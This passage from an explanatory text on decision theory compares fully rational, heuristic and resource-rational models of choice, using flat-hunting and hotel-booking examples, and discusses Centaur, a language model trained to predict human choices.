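In the models described so far, people ignore information to save time or effort. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that ignoring information can also make a decision more accurate. In their approach, which they call ecological rationality, a heuristic is rational if it suits the environment in which a person uses it.

Their main argument is about learning from small samples. Suppose the flat hunter wants to predict how much she would enjoy living in a flat with a balcony. A balcony really adds 3 points, but she doesn't know that. She has lived in four flats with balconies and four without, and other things made her enjoyment vary between flats with a standard deviation of about 10 points. If she compares the two averages, her estimate of what a balcony adds will have a standard deviation of about 7 points. She will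 conclude that balconies make flats worse one time in three. If she ignores balconies, she will be wrong by only 3 points.

In general,

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a method is off on average, and variance is how much its answers change from one sample to another. Ignoring the balcony has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its expected squared error is 9. Comparing the averages has no bias and a variance of 50, so its expected squared error is 50. She would need to have lived in 23 flats of each kind before comparing the averages had the smaller expected error. Statisticians call her mistake overfitting, because she has treated chance variation in a small sample as a pattern. She would do better to ignore balconies even if the comparison took no time or effort.

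In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested this on 20 real data sets, covering subjects such as house prices and school drop-out rates. The task was to say which of two items scored higher, such as which house had sold for more. Take-the-best used only the most reliable clue that distinguished the two items, while multiple regression, a standard statistical method, weighed all the clues together. Regression did slightly better on the cases both methods had learned from (77% correct against 75%), but take-the-best did better on new cases (71% against 68%).

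The usual reply is that regression is a poor benchmark when data are scarce. Someone who expects most features of a flat to matter little can allow for that without ignoring them. If the flat hunter expects a feature like a balcony to add or take away about 3 points, then by Bayes' rule she should keep only about 15% of the difference she has observed. Her typical error is then 2.8, a little better than the 3 she would get by ignoring balconies and far better than the 7 she would get by using the full difference. More generally, Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love proved in 2018 that take-the-best and a similar heuristic are equivalent to Bayesian inference with infinitely strong prior beliefs. In their simulations, a prior of moderate strength always did better than either the heuristics or ordinary regression.

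This reply is mathematically correct, but it assumes that she has a suitable prior. If she expected such features to matter by about 20 points, she would keep 89% of the observed difference and her typical error would be 6.3, twice what it would be if she ignored balconies. Even with a suitable prior, she improves on the heuristic by only 0.2 points. That might not be worth the effort of calculating, so the heuristic could still be the better choice under a bounded model.

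Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, gives a different argument for heuristics. Many modellers of bounded rationality start from the ideal Bayesian answer and look for the best way to approximate it, often by sampling. Davis cites work showing that a non-Bayesian heuristic can sometimes beat an approximation that uses the same limited resources. A modeller who considers only sampling will therefore find the best number of samples, as Vul and colleagues did, but may miss a better procedure of another kind. Davis recommends that modellers also ask how people should represent a problem, since a good representation can make the calculation easier.

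### Disagreements about facts and disagreements about words

Part of this dispute is about why people ignore information, and experiments can test this. If the flat hunter ignores balconies to save effort, she should start to consider them when more is at stake, for example if she is buying instead of renting. If she ignores them because she has too little experience to judge, higher stakes alone shouldn't change that, but living in more flats should. If she has both reasons, both changes should have an effect.

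Overfitting can't explain why people ignored information in the experiment by Krueger and colleagues. The probabilities were on the screen, and a click revealed the exact payoff, so there was no pattern to learn from a small sample. People who left free cells covered gained no accuracy by doing so. They were either saving effort or making a mistake. The case for ecological rationality is strongest when people do have to learn from a small sample, such as when they use a few past sales to predict which house sold for more.

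How often everyday problems resemble each of these is also a factual question, but it is much harder to answer because nobody has a list of all the decisions people face.

Other disagreements are mostly about words. If the man with the Everest question stops after five steps and answers 80, some psychologists will call his answer a bias and others will call it rational, though they can agree about everything he did and why. Some resource-rational modellers describe their approach as a version of ecological rationality, since they too judge a heuristic by how well it works in the setting a person has adapted to. They explicitly include the costs of thinking, while Gigerenzer and his colleagues stress the structure of the environment.

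Experiments can't settle whether people ought to meet the resource-rational standard, but the question isn't only about the meaning of words. Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, accepts resource-rational analysis as a method for studying the mind but finds the case for it as a standard of rationality unconvincing. Suppose a man hates forms so much that, when his costs are subtracted from his benefits, the best time for him to spend choosing a pension is one minute. His sister may accept the calculation and still think he ought to spend the evening on the choice.

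### Whether a bounded model can fit anything

The most serious objection to bounded models is that the modeller can choose the costs of thinking. If people seem to think too little, the modeller can add a cost that makes the amount they think seem right. The five steps of resource-rational analysis even include revising the assumptions when the predictions are wrong. Critics point out that, for most laboratory tasks, a persistent modeller will find a set of limits that makes people look nearly optimal, whether or not those limits exist. For example, if people give too little weight to probabilities that an experimenter has told them, they may be choosing perfectly given a distorted sense of probability, or they may understand the probabilities accurately and choose badly.

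Bates, Sims and Jacobs (2020) complain that resource rationality doesn't restrict what counts as a limit, so the limits in models of memory, perception and choice often have nothing in common. *Sampling as a resource-rational constraint* (2020) argues that the approach can help researchers choose between models that have the same limits, but can't settle a disagreement about which limits people have.

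Resource-rational modellers accept much of this. They reply that they assume the mind is efficient to generate hypotheses about how people think, much as an engineer might work out what an unfamiliar machine does by assuming that its parts have a purpose. They say they aren't trying to prove that people are rational, and that no success of their method could prove it. They also say that a modeller must have evidence for each limit, from earlier research or a new test, though they agree that the field has no settled method for identifying the limits.

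In the hotel example, the objection holds only until the modeller sets the cost. Suppose the woman takes the first hotel worth at least 72. A cost of 3.92 points per hotel makes this optimal, since 28² / 200 = 3.92, and a different cost would make any other threshold optimal. So we can't tell from her one-night bookings whether she is efficient. But once the modeller has set the cost at 3.92, the model predicts that she will hold out for a hotel worth 86 points a night when she books for four nights. If she still stops at 72, the modeller has to admit a mistake or claim that the cost of judging a hotel has quadrupled. That claim would need separate evidence, such as a measurement of how long she spends on each hotel.

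A model can also fail to match people's behaviour even when the modeller is free to choose the cost of thinking. When Krueger and colleagues added a hidden cost to each click and set it to match the average number of clicks, it explained less than a quarter of the points that people had failed to earn. A more elaborate cost might explain more, but people were still well short of efficient after accounting for the simple one. The objection is strongest against a model fitted to a single condition. It is much weaker if the modeller fixes the costs in advance, or estimates them in one condition and uses them to predict behaviour in the others.

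### Models trained on human choices

A modeller who only wants good predictions can skip all three accounts and train a general-purpose program on a large number of human decisions. In 2025, Marcel Binz and others published Centaur, a language model they had trained further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the behaviour of people it had not been trained on better than existing psychological models did. It also predicted behaviour well after some changes to the tasks, such as a new cover story.

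This challenges anyone who defends a bounded model on its predictive accuracy. A good theory of choice should predict almost as well as such a program on the tasks the theory covers, and a large gap suggests that the theory has missed a regularity in how people choose.

Critics doubt that Centaur predicts for the right reasons. Jeffrey Bowers and others reported that it could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory in which people manage about seven. Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu found that it could still predict many choices after they removed the task description, perhaps because people's earlier choices often predict their next one. Neither result makes its predictions less accurate on the experiments it was built for. But the memory test is a reason for caution in using Centaur to learn about human limits, because a program can reproduce the choices that people make with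 a limited memory without having that limit itself.

The difference matters when conditions change in a way the training data don't cover. If a hotel website doubled each page's loading time, a program trained on old bookings would have no basis for predicting that customers would lower their standards. A bounded model would use the longer wait to predict how much they would lower them. The prediction might be wrong, but the modeller would know which assumption to check.

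### Which account to use for which purpose

The fully rational model is the right model for measuring how much people lose. To say that participants earned 57.1% of what they could have, we need to calculate what they could have earned, preferably both with and without the cost of thinking. The fully rational model can also predict well when the cost of thinking is small compared with the stakes and people are well practised, or when a company uses a computer to choose.

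Heuristics are most useful for giving advice and for describing a settled routine. A nurse with two minutes can follow a three-question rule but can't maximise expected utility. When there are few past cases, the rule may also predict better than a formula that uses all the available information. Before recommending a rule, it is worth testing it on cases that weren't used to build it and checking how well it works when conditions change.

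To predict how behaviour will respond to new stakes, deadlines or prices, a modeller needs a bounded model in which the cost of thinking is measured separately from the behaviour it is meant to explain. The model will usually predict the direction of the change better than its size, since people in these experiments tended to respond in the right direction but by the wrong amount. If conditions will stay the same and there is plenty of data on past choices, a program trained on that data will probably predict better, and the modeller can use it to find where the theory needs work.

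The choice of model matters most when inferring what people want. Suppose the woman books the fourth hotel on the list. Under the fully rational model, she prefers it to the other 19. Under the bounded model, she prefers it to the three above it and found it good enough to stop searching, but she may never have considered the other 16. A website that used the fully rational model would treat hotels she hadn't looked at as ones she disliked, and might stop showing them to her.
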